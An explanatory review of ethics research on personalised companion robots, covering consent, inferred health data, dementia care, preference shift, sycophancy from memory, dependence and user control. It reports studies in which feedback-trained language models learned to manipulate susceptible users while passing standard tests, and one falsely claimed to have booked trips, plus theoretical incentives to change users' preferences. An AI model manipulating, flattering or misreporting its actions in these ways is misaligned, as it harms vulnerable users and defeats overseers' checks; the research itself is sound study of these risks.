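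If a robot that makes 20 small adjustments a day had to announce each one, it would issue 7,300 notices a year. An owner who had to approve them all would soon stop using it, and the constant notices would spoil the contact she bought the robot for. The robot should still ask for her consent, but she can agree to a type of change and its limits instead of each adjustment, and look up the details when she wants them. Yun and colleagues favour a similar approach, "translucent design", in which the system explains itself on demand.

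### What a microphone gives away

Consent forms for robot studies usually list the sensors, but Andriella and colleagues point out that participants agree to the collection of audio, video or interaction records, often without knowing what researchers will infer from them. Researchers may withhold this deliberately, because people who know what is being studied may behave differently. Buyers of commercial robots lack the same information, and they don't have the ethical oversight that research gets.

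Anyone who speaks seems to accept that listeners will draw the conclusions people expect from ordinary listening. A visitor who hears someone cough, for example, may infer without permission that she has a cold. This acceptance doesn't extend to conclusions that depend on combining months of recordings, which no visitor could draw.

Suppose one robot owner in ten is depressed, and slow speech, restless nights and unreturned calls are each twice as common among depressed owners as among other owners. Any one of these signs raises the probability of depression only from 10% to 18%, but all three together raise it to 47% if they are otherwise independent. The robot can make this inference even if the owner has said nothing about her mood and might not mind it noticing any one of the signs.

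If the inference is correct, the robot now stores a fact about her health that she may not have told her daughter or recognised herself. But at 47% accuracy, the inference is slightly more likely to be wrong. In that case, the robot may start treating her as fragile, and she can't dispute the label because she doesn't know it exists.

Andriella and colleagues argue that the distinctive privacy harm of personalised robots comes from such inferences rather than from the data the robot collects. They draw on contextual integrity, which holds that information should move only in ways that fit the setting in which people gave it. Someone who chats to a companion robot about her evening expects it to reply, but does not expect it to add what she says to a health profile. The harm can occur without a hacker or a careless employee, and it continues for as long as the profile exists. The robot cannot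 detect the harm because nothing in its data indicates that it has inferred more than she meant to disclose.

Companion robots could soon infer a lot about their owners. A robot with data like those from the home sensors that Valentine and colleagues describe might have evidence of dementia before its owner suspects anything, and the owner may never have decided whether she would want to know. European data protection law requires organisations to limit data to a stated purpose, but Andriella and colleagues note that this is hard to apply to a robot meant for open-ended company, because almost any fact about a person could help it be a better companion.

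A companion robot's behaviour can also reveal what it has inferred about its user. A friend who hears the robot ask unusually easy quiz questions may conclude that the owner's memory is failing. Visitors' own privacy is at risk too, since a mobile robot with a microphone may be collecting information about them without their consent.

### Three cases

The consent argument gives different results depending on what the robot reads, what it changes and why.

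| | Standing ten centimetres further back | No longer suggesting calls to a daughter | Asking when the user is easiest to persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Gaze and shifting in her seat | Her refusals | Tone of voice, time of day, past agreement |
| Change | Distance | A suggestion disappears | Timing of requests |
| Aim | Comfort | Fewer unwelcome suggestions | More agreement |

A robot may choose how far to stay from its owner by watching how she sits. She probably doesn't know that it does this, but that matters little because she can see where the robot is and pull her chair closer, and nearly everyone would endorse the aim of keeping a comfortable distance. A general agreement that the robot may adapt to her seems sufficient. But months of records of how restlessly she sits could reveal pain or a tremor, so she might reasonably accept the movement and object to the robot keeping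 those records.

When a robot suggests that its owner call her daughter, she may not realise that her refusals add up. Suppose the robot starts with an estimated 60% chance that she will accept, multiplies that estimate by 0.9 after each refusal, and stops suggesting calls once it falls below 40%. Four refusals bring it down to 39%, so saying no on four evenings because of a sore throat would be enough to end the suggestions. After that, the robot gets no new evidence unless it deliberately tries again. The owner is unlikely to notice that the suggestions have stopped, and her daughter gets fewer calls without knowing why.

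The aim is defensible, since it would be unkind to keep recommending a call to someone who has quarrelled with her daughter. But their relationship is at stake, and the robot could find out the reason by asking whether she would like the suggestions to stop. Asking takes a few seconds, so it is difficult to justify stopping them without her consent.

A robot that tries to persuade its owner could learn when she is least likely to refuse. For example, it might find that she agrees to 30% of its requests in the morning and 60% late at night, when she is tired. The method is close to ElliQ's availability score, but that score estimates whether she will respond, and a refusal counts as a response.

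It can be acceptable for a robot to use what it has learned about when its user is easiest to persuade. Andriella and colleagues allow influence that serves the user's own goals, is transparent and leaves room for informed refusal. An owner who wants to exercise more might ask the robot to prompt her when she is most likely to give in, much as people ask friends to drag them to the gym. If the robot uses the same knowledge to sell her a subscription and doesn't tell her, it meets none of these conditions. Its designer can't call the influence trivial or plausibly claim that she would have approved. A robot that has learned to keep a comfortable distance would still be comfortable to sit near if she knew why it had moved back, but the sales technique works partly because she doesn't know about it, which brings it close to manipulation.

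### When the user cannot notice or consent

All of this assumes that the owner could notice a change if someone pointed it out. In *Somebody That I Used to Know*, Kubota, Pourebadi and colleagues (2021) consider robots for people with dementia, who may not be able to. They warn that personalisation makes users "unwitting recipients" of opaque systems, which combine data over long periods to predict behaviour. This undermines informed consent for anyone, but a person with dementia may also forget how the robot behaved yesterday, fail to follow an explanation, or believe that the robot is human. Many people with dementia also become more confused and anxious towards evening, so what they agree to at breakfast may be a poor guide to what they want at supper.

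Kubota and colleagues identify four main risks: unsafe care from inaccurate personalisation, loss of autonomy, social isolation, and designs that exploit the user. Inaccuracy is a particular problem for robots that learn from involuntary signals, such as facial expressions. Face-analysis software works fairly well on older adults without dementia but is much less accurate on those with it. A robot that judges comfort from faces will therefore make more mistakes with people who have dementia, who are also the least able to correct it.

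Kubota and colleagues give an example of lost autonomy that came from a carer. A woman with dementia, diabetes and cancer wanted more than ten ice lollies a day, which upset her stomach and her blood sugar. Carers suggested that a robot could "be the bad guy" and refuse her. A personalised robot might instead distract her with a subject it has learned she enjoys, such as her garden. This would be kinder and would probably work better, but Kubota and colleagues point out that it still restricts her autonomy. It is also harder to resist than a refusal, which she could argue with, because she may not realise that the robot is distracting her.

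Human carers also use deception. One let a former accountant believe that she was now the accountant for the organisation that cared for her, out of respect for her expertise. Some scholars accept deception that serves the person's interests, while others call it a moral failure. Kubota and colleagues leave open how far robots should go. Wang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 26 studies in *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* and found too little evidence to say which features of a robot's design deceive people. They also note that others usually decide about deception on the person's behalf, and that studies of what people with dementia think about it rely mainly on reflections after the event. A designer who claims that a user would have approved of a hidden adaptation is therefore often relying on someone else's guess.

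Dementia care has three established ways to obtain consent. The person can consent directly while she is able to, she can write down her wishes in advance, or someone else can decide for her. Kubota and colleagues cite a proposal to combine the three, but each has a weakness when the robot keeps learning. Her direct consent may lapse as her condition progresses. An advance directive cannot list adaptations that the robot has yet to develop. A relative who decides for her may benefit from the robot's influence, for example if it keeps her quiet in the evenings.

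Kubota and colleagues recommend "ongoing consent", in which the robot explains itself and asks again at several points, using pictures, gestures or music if the person can no longer communicate in words. The person can withdraw at any time by saying so or by showing distress. This is a sensible safeguard for a robot that follows a fixed programme, but it is less reliable for one that learns from the person's reactions, because the robot may get better at preventing the distress that would count as refusal.

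## How an adapting robot changes its user

A robot that learns how to keep its owner calm also changes her. The owner may want to be changed, as when she buys a robot exercise coach. Researchers worry about preference shift, manipulation and dependence, any of which could explain why an owner goes out less after a year with her robot.

A robot can shift a user's preferences by suggesting quiet evenings so often that she comes to like them, which may be good or bad for her. It manipulates her if it earns a reward for every minute she spends with it and has learned that a sad voice keeps her at home when she reaches for her coat. It is then using her feelings to serve the company's aims over her own considered interests. She has become dependent on the robot if she still wants to go out but no longer feels able to arrange a lift without it.

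No designer has to intend any of this. A robot may suggest quiet evenings only because its default settings include few outings. A robot that learns by trial and error keeps whatever behaviour raises its reward, so it can learn to use the sad voice without anyone programming it to. A robot that makes every phone call for its owner leaves the owner out of practice. Andriella and colleagues count influence that emerges as a by-product of long personalised contact as manipulation too, though some people would say that manipulation requires intent. The broader definition suits learning robots, because the effect on the owner is the same with or without intent, and somebody did choose the reward.

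Chatbots have already shown a mild form of this influence on users. In a two-day pilot for *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 119 people talked to a language model about their relationships. The model sometimes made the conversations more emotional, so the researchers instructed it not to before the main trial.

### When both sides adapt

A small model shows how a robot can shift a preference while apparently just learning it. The model is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. Let *w* be the number of social outings a week that the owner wants and *r* the number the robot suggests. Each week her wish moves a fraction *a* of the way towards the robot's behaviour, and the robot moves a fraction *b* of the way towards her wish:

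new *w* = *w* + *a*(*r* − *w*)

new *r* = *r* + *b*(*w* − *r*)

Suppose she wants 5 outings, the robot suggests 1, *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.3. In the first week, the number she wants falls by 0.1 × 4, to 4.6, and the number the robot suggests rises by 0.3 × 4, to 2.2.

| Week | Outings she wants | Outings the robot suggests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 4.60 | 2.20 | 2.40 |
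| 2 | 4.36 | 2.92 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 4.13 | 3.61 | 0.52 |
| 8 | 4.02 | 3.95 | 0.07 |

The gap shrinks by *a* + *b*, or 40%, every week. She closes *a*/(*a* + *b*) of the original gap, which is a quarter, or one outing. The robot closes the rest, so both settle at 4.

By then the robot predicts her wish perfectly. An engineer who checked only its accuracy would conclude that it had learned what she wanted, and would miss that it had also led her to want one fewer outing a week. The final figures would look the same if she had wanted 4 outings a week all along. To tell the two cases apart, the engineer would need a record of what she wanted at the start and some idea of how her wishes would have changed without the robot.

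In this model, a robot that adapts faster changes its owner less. If *b* were only 0.1, both would settle at 3, and if the robot never adapted, her wish would fall to 1. The robot's default settings therefore matter a good deal, because they determine which way it pulls her. Slow learning keeps a robot from overreacting to one bad evening, but it also gives those defaults more time to influence her.

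The model assumes that the robot reads her wish without error, that *a* and *b* stay constant, and that nothing else affects how often she wants to go out. The last assumption matters most. Suppose friends and old habits also pull her wish back towards 5, by 2% of the remaining distance each week. Her wish then falls to about 4.1 in the seventh week before slowly recovering. Both she and the robot eventually return to 5, but after 48 weeks she has regained only about half of the drop. The strength of these pulls determines whether a robot shifts preferences permanently, temporarily or hardly at all, and none of the studies described here measured it in people who live with robots.

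### Predictions that come true

A robot's model of its owner can also stay wrong because the robot never collects the evidence that would correct it, as with the Astro that kept returning to the same room. Andriella and colleagues call this confirmation bias. The robot gives weight to behaviour that fits its user model and neglects behaviour that doesn't. The owner also responds to how the robot treats her, which produces more evidence that fits the model.

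A robot's wrong estimate of its user can become accurate because the robot acts on it. Suppose that in November a robot estimates that a woman can walk for only ten minutes, when she could manage twenty. It suggests ten-minute walks all winter, and its confidence grows as she completes every one. Because it never suggests a longer walk, it can't detect the error. By March she may really be unable to walk for more than ten minutes, partly because of the robot's suggestions.

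Andriella and colleagues consider this especially serious in education and rehabilitation, where a robot that keeps underestimating a person can hold back her abilities as well as spoil her experience of it. The robot cannot easily detect the problem because it scores well on its own measure of performance. They therefore want researchers to check separately how accurately the model represents the person and what range of behaviour it still allows for.

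### Rewards that a system can influence

Most reinforcement learning assumes that the reward stays fixed while the system learns to earn it. If the reward comes from a person's reactions, the system can also earn more by changing the person. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this problem using a mathematical model in which the reward depends on the person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can alter that state.

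In one example, a system can either show a user, Bob, conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes such material, so the system loses 100 points the first time it shows him any. But that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he values each further exposure at 100 points. Over three steps the system scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. If it plans at least three steps ahead and scores each exposure by Bob's preferences at the time, its best policy is to convert him.

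Another of their examples is closer to a companion robot. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant is trained to increase her future satisfaction, and it has learned that she is more satisfied when it soothes her worries about health than when it reminds her of them. It soothes them, and she goes back to fast food, sincerely content. She would have been horrified by this when she made the request, so an engineer has to decide whether the assistant should serve her earlier or later preferences.

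Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible answers and found a flaw in each. Five of them apply readily to a robot at home.

| What the robot tries to maximise | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Her satisfaction at each moment | It may pay to turn her into someone easier to satisfy |
| Her judgement at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Her judgement at the start | The robot may hold her to wishes she would have outgrown |
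| Only her next reaction | The robot cannot plan slow influence, but may still choose quick pleasures that she later regrets |
| Only changes that every version of her would prefer to the robot doing nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

Relying on a user's initial judgement can lead to lasting unhappiness. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate being one. A system that acts on this ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

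The researchers measure influence against what would have happened if the system had done nothing. In the outings model, the owner's wish would have stayed at 5 outings without the robot, so the robot's influence is one outing. In a real home, nobody can observe that alternative. The work is purely theoretical, with small examples whose numbers the researchers chose. It proves that a system can have an incentive to change people, but not that a particular robot will discover how.

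Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a language model would learn to manipulate users to get better ratings. They further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told the chatbot about a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs, and some rated it higher if it encouraged them. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging those users to give in.

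The researchers then made only 2% of the users susceptible in this way. The model learned to recognise them from hints about their character and encouraged their harmful wishes, while it gave the other 98% sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model. Adding safety examples to the training did little to stop the behaviour. Removing harmful conversations from the training data sometimes led to subtler manipulation. For example, a model with a broken booking tool first learned to tell users it had booked their trip. With harmful conversations filtered out, it learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

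Language models played all the users, and the researchers decided how those users would react. The experiment therefore shows what training on feedback can produce if a few people reward bad advice, but it doesn't estimate how many people do. Whether the result applies to a companion robot also depends on whose feedback the robot learns from. A robot that learns only from its owner has no other users to treat differently. A company that trains one model on ratings from thousands of homes is doing much the same thing as the researchers, and some of its customers will be lonely or have dementia. Its average satisfaction score would not reveal whether the robot was giving those customers bad advice.

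### Memory and flattery

Later studies have looked at a milder problem in newer models called sycophancy, the tendency to agree with people too readily. Long-term memory gives a model more opportunities for it. *PersistBench* distinguishes three ways stored memories lead to flattery. The model may repeat a belief the user once expressed, praise her in terms that match her self-image, or defer to expertise she once claimed. It can do so even when her question is neutral and she doesn't press it to agree.

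Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, measured how much memory changes a model's answers. They used language models to write conversations in which a user expresses a plausible mistake about science, medicine or morals. They then asked a model a related question, giving it either the whole conversation or the notes a commercial memory system had made from it. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched from a correct answer to one that matched the user's mistake.

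| What GPT-5.2 received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The main cause seems to be the note-taking. A model given the whole conversation can see any objections the assistant raised, but Mem0 reduced each moral conversation to one or two short notes, which tended to keep the user's opinion and lose the objection. If the user admitted her mistake during the conversation, the rate with Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. The notes made the model follow the user whether or not she was right, so memory could also help. When she had been right about a moral question and the model would otherwise have been wrong, the notes corrected it at least 72% of the time.

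Bensal and colleagues work for Writer, an AI company, and their conversations were artificial. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real ones. Thirty-eight American students used a chatbot for two weeks, and the researchers then had five models answer requests for personal advice with and without each student's history. A memory profile of the student increased excessive agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference in Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1, so remembering a user evidently does not always make a model agree too much.

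People tend to like flattery, so a system that learns from their reactions has difficulty avoiding it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who had discussed a conflict with a flattering model were less willing to repair the conflict, perhaps partly because the flattering answers mentioned the other person less often. They also trusted that model more, rated its answers more highly and were more likely to say they would use it again.

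These findings come from text chatbots, but they probably carry over to what a companion robot says, because a robot with the same language model and memory system would produce similar words. Suppose an owner tells her robot that her sister is selfish, and the robot gently suggests that the sister may just be busy. If the robot's memory keeps only the owner's complaint, its advice a month later about whether to ring her sister will start from the assumption that the sister is selfish. The studies provide much less evidence about movement, timing or tone of voice.

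### Influence that wears off

People learn about robots too, and may stop responding to them. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022) reported that a common method for influencing people became less effective over repeated encounters. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail. Forty-five people online and ten in a driving simulator met an autonomous car 36 times, and the car was rewarded for slowing them down. At first they tended to give way, but by the end they passed it more often or got further along the road.

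The same researchers then looked for ways to make a robot's influence last. Eleven people walked back and forth across a room to fetch blocks while a drone crossed their path, 25 times with each of two control methods. Under the first method, the drone always gave way at the same distance. The second gave the drone an additional reward for keeping people uncertain about its goal, so it switched unpredictably between pushing ahead and giving way, and it spent significantly less time backing off. In a further driving study with 20 people, participants found the car that best kept its influence the hardest to predict.

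A companion robot might lose its influence in the same way, but the comparison is loose. The drivers wanted something that conflicted with the car's aim, and they could see their score on a screen. An owner whose robot talks her into staying at home has no such score and may not realise there is anything to resist. The drone result is more worrying because it gives a designer who wants lasting influence a reason to make a robot's aims hard to read. Dautenhahn wanted a companion to be predictable so that people could get along with it, and predictability may also help them resist it.

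### Does a body make a robot more persuasive?

Research on persuasion by chatbots would understate the risk from robots if people trust a physical machine more. Andriella and colleagues collected mixed evidence on whether they do. A review of 65 studies found that a physical body improved people's opinion of an artificial agent and could improve their performance on tasks. In healthcare settings, people trusted a robot more than a tablet and followed its instructions more readily. Personalised lessons also produced greater learning gains when the tutor was physically present than when it was only a voice or a figure on a screen.

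Other experiments found no difference in trust between a robot and its on-screen version, or between a robot and a smart speaker. In the speaker comparison, people were still more willing to keep using the robot after it made mistakes. In the on-screen comparison, which lasted longer, trust in the robot rose in later sessions. A single rating after a short visit could miss both effects. Children who played with a robot and its on-screen version liked them about equally, and enjoyed the robot more only when it gestured.

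A body therefore seems likely to increase a robot's influence in some settings, but designers cannot assume the same advantage everywhere. Liking a robot, trusting it and obeying it are different things, and few of these comparisons measured whether people did something they would otherwise have refused. A body may even make some influence easier to notice, as with the feeding robot whose users saw it respond to them.

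The robot's role may matter as much as its body. Andriella and colleagues point out that people expect competence and care from a therapist, tutor or carer, so they examine a robot's advice less closely when it takes on one of these roles. A screen can take on such a role too, but a robot that has gained a user's trust can also act physically, for example by fetching biscuits or putting away walking shoes.

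It is also uncertain how much personalising a message adds to its persuasiveness. Akbulut and colleagues cite research in which messages that ChatGPT had matched to people's personalities or politics were more persuasive than general ones, but also a study of political arguments in which personalisation had only a small effect compared with the choice of model, its training and its rhetorical strategy. A robot that knows its owner well may still persuade her mainly because it is fluent and always available.

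### Helping someone or doing it for her

A person depends on a robot if she can no longer do something without it, or feels distressed when it is gone. Dependence isn't always harmful. People depend on glasses, and a woman who takes the right tablets because her robot reminds her is better off than one who forgets them. Andriella and colleagues distinguish support, which increases a person's ability to act, from substitution, which replaces her judgement or action.

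The same help can be support for one person and substitution for another. Suppose a robot calls a taxi whenever its owner mentions the shops. If she can't hear well enough to use the telephone, she gains an outing. If she could make the call herself with a bit of effort, she still gains an outing but loses practice and perhaps the confidence to deal with strangers. Substitution may become support as her hearing declines, so the robot has to keep reassessing which one it is providing.

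Ordinary measures of success can hide a user's loss of ability. A robot that makes all the decisions will score well for completed tasks, user satisfaction and saved effort. To detect the loss, researchers would have to compare what the owner can do when the robot is switched off with what she could do before it arrived. For this reason, Andriella and colleagues recommend measuring autonomy, confidence and retained skills over time.

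One concern is learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they have come to expect that their efforts make no difference. Much of this concern is based on other kinds of automation, including teaching software that helps so much that students become passive. There is less direct evidence from robots. Andriella and colleagues cite a care-home resident who refused to sleep without the robotic seal Paro. Plenty of people sleep badly without a familiar object, and a single case can't show how common the problem is, but it does show the need for a plan when the robot is away for repair.

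### What attachment gives and takes

Attachment to a robot can do people good. In *Heartstrings and Hardware*, Abbasian and Ashar discuss research in which people with dementia and their family carers spent time with LOVOT, a soft, warm robot that follows people with its eyes and coos. Participants described joy, curiosity and hesitation. Abbasian and Ashar would welcome such a robot if it eases anxiety and starts conversations between people. They fear that care homes will accept it as a sufficient replacement for human company. Residents would then be harmed by the loss of visits, even if they enjoyed the robot as much as ever.

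The best evidence on how attachment grows comes from chatbots. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Adjusting the model's internal activity made some versions talk warmly and encourage a relationship, and made others cool and formal. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cool ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points.

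People's attachment to the chatbot did not decline as their liking for it did. They were about 6 points sadder at the end of conversations with the warm versions, and this sadness increased over the month for everyone, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose the chatbot. They also came to feel less understood by it. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" separating from "liking", as also happens in addiction. The month of conversations did not discernibly improve people's mental or social health. Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, so a robot does not have to be gushing to have this effect.

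Personalisation was not the main cause. Kirk and colleagues gave some participants a model that could use their earlier conversations, and this made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful they found it. Akbulut and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their main trial, in which 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five days. Depending on their group, the chatbot remembered earlier sessions, used their answers to a long questionnaire, or had no personal information about them. Repeated use caused most of the change in how close people felt to the chatbot and how competent and useful they thought it was. Personalisation did affect how people sought advice and what they shared about themselves.

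An unpersonalised robot could therefore also create attachment just by being there every day. But these trials lasted days or weeks and tested text-only systems, so they can't show what happens when a robot shares someone's home for years. Kirk and colleagues also followed a comparison group of 1,506 people who talked to a chatbot only once in the month. Both groups came from the general British population, and isolated people may respond differently.

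Influence can also help people reach their own goals, as with the heart patients in Bogotá. In the outings model, suppose a recently widowed woman wants only 1 outing a week and her robot suggests 5. With the same values of *a* and *b*, both settle at 2. If she had asked for help getting out more and is glad of it afterwards, the shift passes even the strictest test that Carroll and colleagues propose, because both before and after the shift she prefers this robot to one that did nothing. A robot that adapted more slowly would get her to 3, but would also spend more weeks suggesting outings she didn't yet want.

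### When the service ends

Many companion robots rely on their maker's servers, so a company can end the relationship by closing down. In 2019, Jibo robots played their owners a message saying that the servers would soon be switched off, thanked them for their companionship and danced. Some owners told reporters they were grieving. In December 2024, the American company Embodied announced it was closing and that Moxie, its robot for children aged about 5 to 10, would stop working. It gave parents a letter to help them explain the shutdown to their children, and some parents posted videos of their children crying. The company later released software that let technically skilled owners run the robot from a home computer.

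These press reports and videos don't show how many children were upset or for how long. The distress was foreseeable, since Embodied wrote the letter in advance. Jan Worrell's worry about her ElliQ during a power cut suggests that adults can feel something similar even when the loss is temporary.

Andriella and colleagues argue that at the end of a robot's life, its makers should delete or securely retire personal data, support people who have become attached, and help those who relied on the robot to regain their independence. The duties to protect privacy and to support attached users can conflict. The user model records the owner's habits and health, which is a good reason to erase it, but it also contains much of what tailored the robot to her. If the company deletes it, even an identical replacement will have to learn about her from scratch.

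## Making personalisation visible and correctable

An owner can have some control over her user model while the robot is still in use. This control has five parts: knowing that the robot adapts, seeing what its model of her contains, correcting that model, limiting the adaptation, and ending it. A robot may offer some of these without the others. HARMONI, for example, shows a user's profile on a screen, but spotting a mistake there is of little use to her unless she can correct it.

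Suppose the woman recovering from a fall has agreed with her physiotherapist to do balance exercises three evenings a week, and her robot suggests them on those evenings. She grumbles at most of the suggestions and then does the exercises. Every complaint lowers the robot's reward, so after eight weeks it stops suggesting exercise and offers only quizzes. She assumes the course is over, and although her evenings are more pleasant, her legs are getting weaker.

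### Whether to personalise at all

Andriella and colleagues make five recommendations for personalised robots:

1. Decide whether the setting needs personalisation, and how much.
2. Keep people from trusting the robot too much or becoming too engaged with it.
3. Let users and carers inspect and override its behaviour.
4. Audit its models continuously for bias.
5. Settle who is responsible for harm.

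Every personalised robot brings some risk, so designers should first ask whether personalisation is needed. They should decide which behaviours will adapt, how far, and what data this requires. They should also ask whether people want the robot, since some older adults find it infantilising to have a companion robot imposed on them.

As an example, Andriella and colleagues sketch a robot that gives cognitive training to people with mild cognitive impairment. People differ in ability, tiredness and motivation, so the robot adapts the difficulty of the training, how often it gives reminders and how it encourages them, but nothing else. It stores only information related to the training.

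By the same reasoning, the exercise robot should learn how difficult to make the exercises, because the woman's balance changes from week to week. It does not need to learn whether to suggest them, because she has already decided that. A timetable for Monday, Wednesday and Friday would have prevented the problem. It would take her a few minutes to set up, though she would have to change it herself whenever her knee hurt.

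### Telling her what changed

If the robot does learn when to suggest exercise, it could explain the change aloud: "I've stopped suggesting your exercises because you complained 20 times out of 24. Shall I start again?" In a few seconds, she would learn what changed and why, and could undo it. Andriella and colleagues also recommend explanations on demand, and signals that show when a robot is recording, transmitting or using stored data. If the robot listens all day, a recording light is of little use to her because it never goes off. A signal that the robot is using an old memory would be more informative.

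A robot's spoken explanation of its behaviour may be false. When a neural network has chosen the behaviour, a language model can write a plausible reason without access to the real one. If a robot says it stopped making certain suggestions because the user complained about them, engineers can test this by removing the complaints from a copy of its data and checking whether the suggestions return. If they don't, something else caused the change.

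Even when the robot explains itself truthfully, the user can give a poor answer if it asks at a bad time. If it asks after supper, when she is tired, she will probably tell it not to start again, but she might answer differently at breakfast.

### Letting her read and edit the model

A readable user model could contain an entry like this: "Exercise: dislikes. Evidence: 20 complaints since 3 March. Effect: no suggestions since 28 April." Keeping the evidence separate from the conclusion lets a user correct the conclusion without disputing the evidence. A user who did complain but still wants to exercise can change "dislikes" to "grumbles, but wants to do it".

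Andriella and colleagues want users to see what a robot has inferred about them as well as the data it has collected. But an owner may not want to come across an inference such as "possible memory decline" while checking her music settings, so she could choose in advance which subjects the robot shows her. If she hides health, though, she loses the chance to correct the robot's mistakes about it.

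At ten seconds per entry, a model with 300 entries would take the owner 50 minutes to read. The robot could instead read out only the entries that changed its behaviour in the past month, which would also suit people who dislike menus. Other people in the house may want to edit the model too. For example, a daughter might enter "wants exercise every day". The robot should therefore record who made each change and let the owner reverse it.

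Editing the text of a user's profile may not change the robot's behaviour. A robot whose language model reads the profile before every reply may respond to the edit at once. A robot that learned by trial and error stores its estimates separately as numbers, so the edit has to change those too. Suppose an edit raises the robot's estimate that exercise is welcome to 80%, but the robot still multiplies that estimate by 0.9 after each complaint and stops suggesting exercise when it falls below 40%. Seven more complaints will end the suggestions again. If the user complains three evenings a week, the correction could last less than three weeks. For it to last, the robot must stop treating the user's complaints as evidence against exercise.

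### Questions, limits and variety

The robot could also ask before it makes a large change. Andriella and colleagues want a human to approve proactive behaviour, such as unnecessary reminders, that might reduce someone's independence before the robot starts it. Dropping a person's exercises without telling them seems at least as serious. Each question uses up some of the user's patience, so the designer has to decide which changes are large enough to ask about.

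Small cuts can add up to a large one even if the robot must ask before it cuts an activity by more than a fifth. If it compares each week with the week before, it can cut exercise suggestions by a tenth every week without ever asking, and after ten weeks three suggestions a week will have become about one. If it instead compares each week with the level the user last approved, it has to ask before the third cut.

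With a fixed limit, the robot doesn't need to ask questions. The designer, or the woman herself, could require at least two exercise suggestions a week whatever the robot learns. She would then get some unwanted suggestions when her knee is bad, unless she can suspend the rule. A robot that loses points for complaints may also learn to make its suggestions while she is dozing and won't complain, so the rule needs to set the hours for suggestions as well as their number. Andriella and colleagues propose another limit, under which a robot may use emotional appeals or persuasive guidance only if the user or another key person has explicitly allowed it.

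A robot can test its old assumptions by deliberately varying its suggestions. For example, a robot that has dropped exercise might suggest it once a month to see whether anything has changed. This works well if the robot dropped an activity after a few unlucky evenings, but here it would make matters worse, because the woman would grumble again and the robot would become more certain. The robot correctly predicted that she would complain but wrongly treated complaining as a reason to stop, and repeating the same suggestion won't reveal that mistake. A different kind of suggestion might help, such as ten minutes of exercise before lunch.

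Variety has a downside for people who find surprises stressful, including some autistic children. For them, Andriella and colleagues recommend introducing new things gradually and openly, with help from carers or clinicians where appropriate.

### Reset, deletion and unlearning

A full reset returns the robot to its default settings. If those include exercise, the suggestions come back the next evening, but the robot also loses the volume she likes, her usual bedtime and her daughter's name. Kiwi needed more than 100 games to settle on a difficulty level, which suggests how long relearning can take. A robot that resets one subject at a time, or restores a copy of the model from March, would lose less. In either case, it will probably again stop suggesting exercise by summer if complaints still lower its reward.

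A user could also freeze the model for a while. One robot for cognitive training would let its users switch off adaptation temporarily and choose different exercises. Freezing keeps new data from making the model worse, but the model also can't adjust as the user changes.

Deletion lets an owner remove information along with everything the robot derived from it. To do this, the robot must record which evidence led to each conclusion, so that it can recalculate from what remains. Keeping that evidence conflicts with another way to protect privacy, which is to store only a running estimate. A robot that does this stores less about its owner, but it cannot remove the effect of one bad fortnight without starting the estimate again.

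Huang and colleagues treat removing observations from a user's profile as a separate operation, which they call profile unlearning. It takes the profile and the observations to forget, and produces a new profile. They propose it as part of a general design and don't report a test with users.

Removing someone from a model that many homes share is harder. In collaborative filtering, her responses helped to set the numbers for quizzes and exercises that the company uses for everyone. Deleting her own list of numbers leaves her influence on those. The company has several ways to remove it:

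- It can retrain the shared model without her data. This is the surest method, but it costs a whole training run.
- It can divide its customers into, say, 20 groups, train a model on each and combine their predictions. One deletion then means retraining one model, but each model learns from less data.
- It can adjust the trained model to cancel out her influence. This is faster, but she will find it difficult to confirm that it worked.

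One user has so little influence on a number averaged over thousands of homes that it probably reveals nothing about her. A language model trained on her conversations is more worrying, because it might repeat something she said. A company that never trains shared models on private conversations has much less to undo.

An owner may also want to keep the robot but turn off some of its personalisation. Andriella and colleagues favour controls that vary with the situation over a single switch. An owner might let the robot watch her movements during exercise, for example, but not when friends visit. The researchers add that the protection people perceive should match the protection they get. A "private mode" that stops the robot talking but not recording would be worse than none, because the owner would speak more freely while it recorded her.

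### Whether control makes people trust a robot too much

An owner who has corrected her robot may assume it is now right about everything else. *Trust Regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) defines trust as calibrated when it matches a system's actual capabilities, and as over-trust when it exceeds them. In *Do it my way!*, Kapoor, Chu and Chen (2023) gave 17 people different amounts of control over an assistive robot, and found that trust and comfort were higher with more customisation. A robot that users have adjusted to their needs may deserve more trust, so this increase isn't necessarily over-trust.

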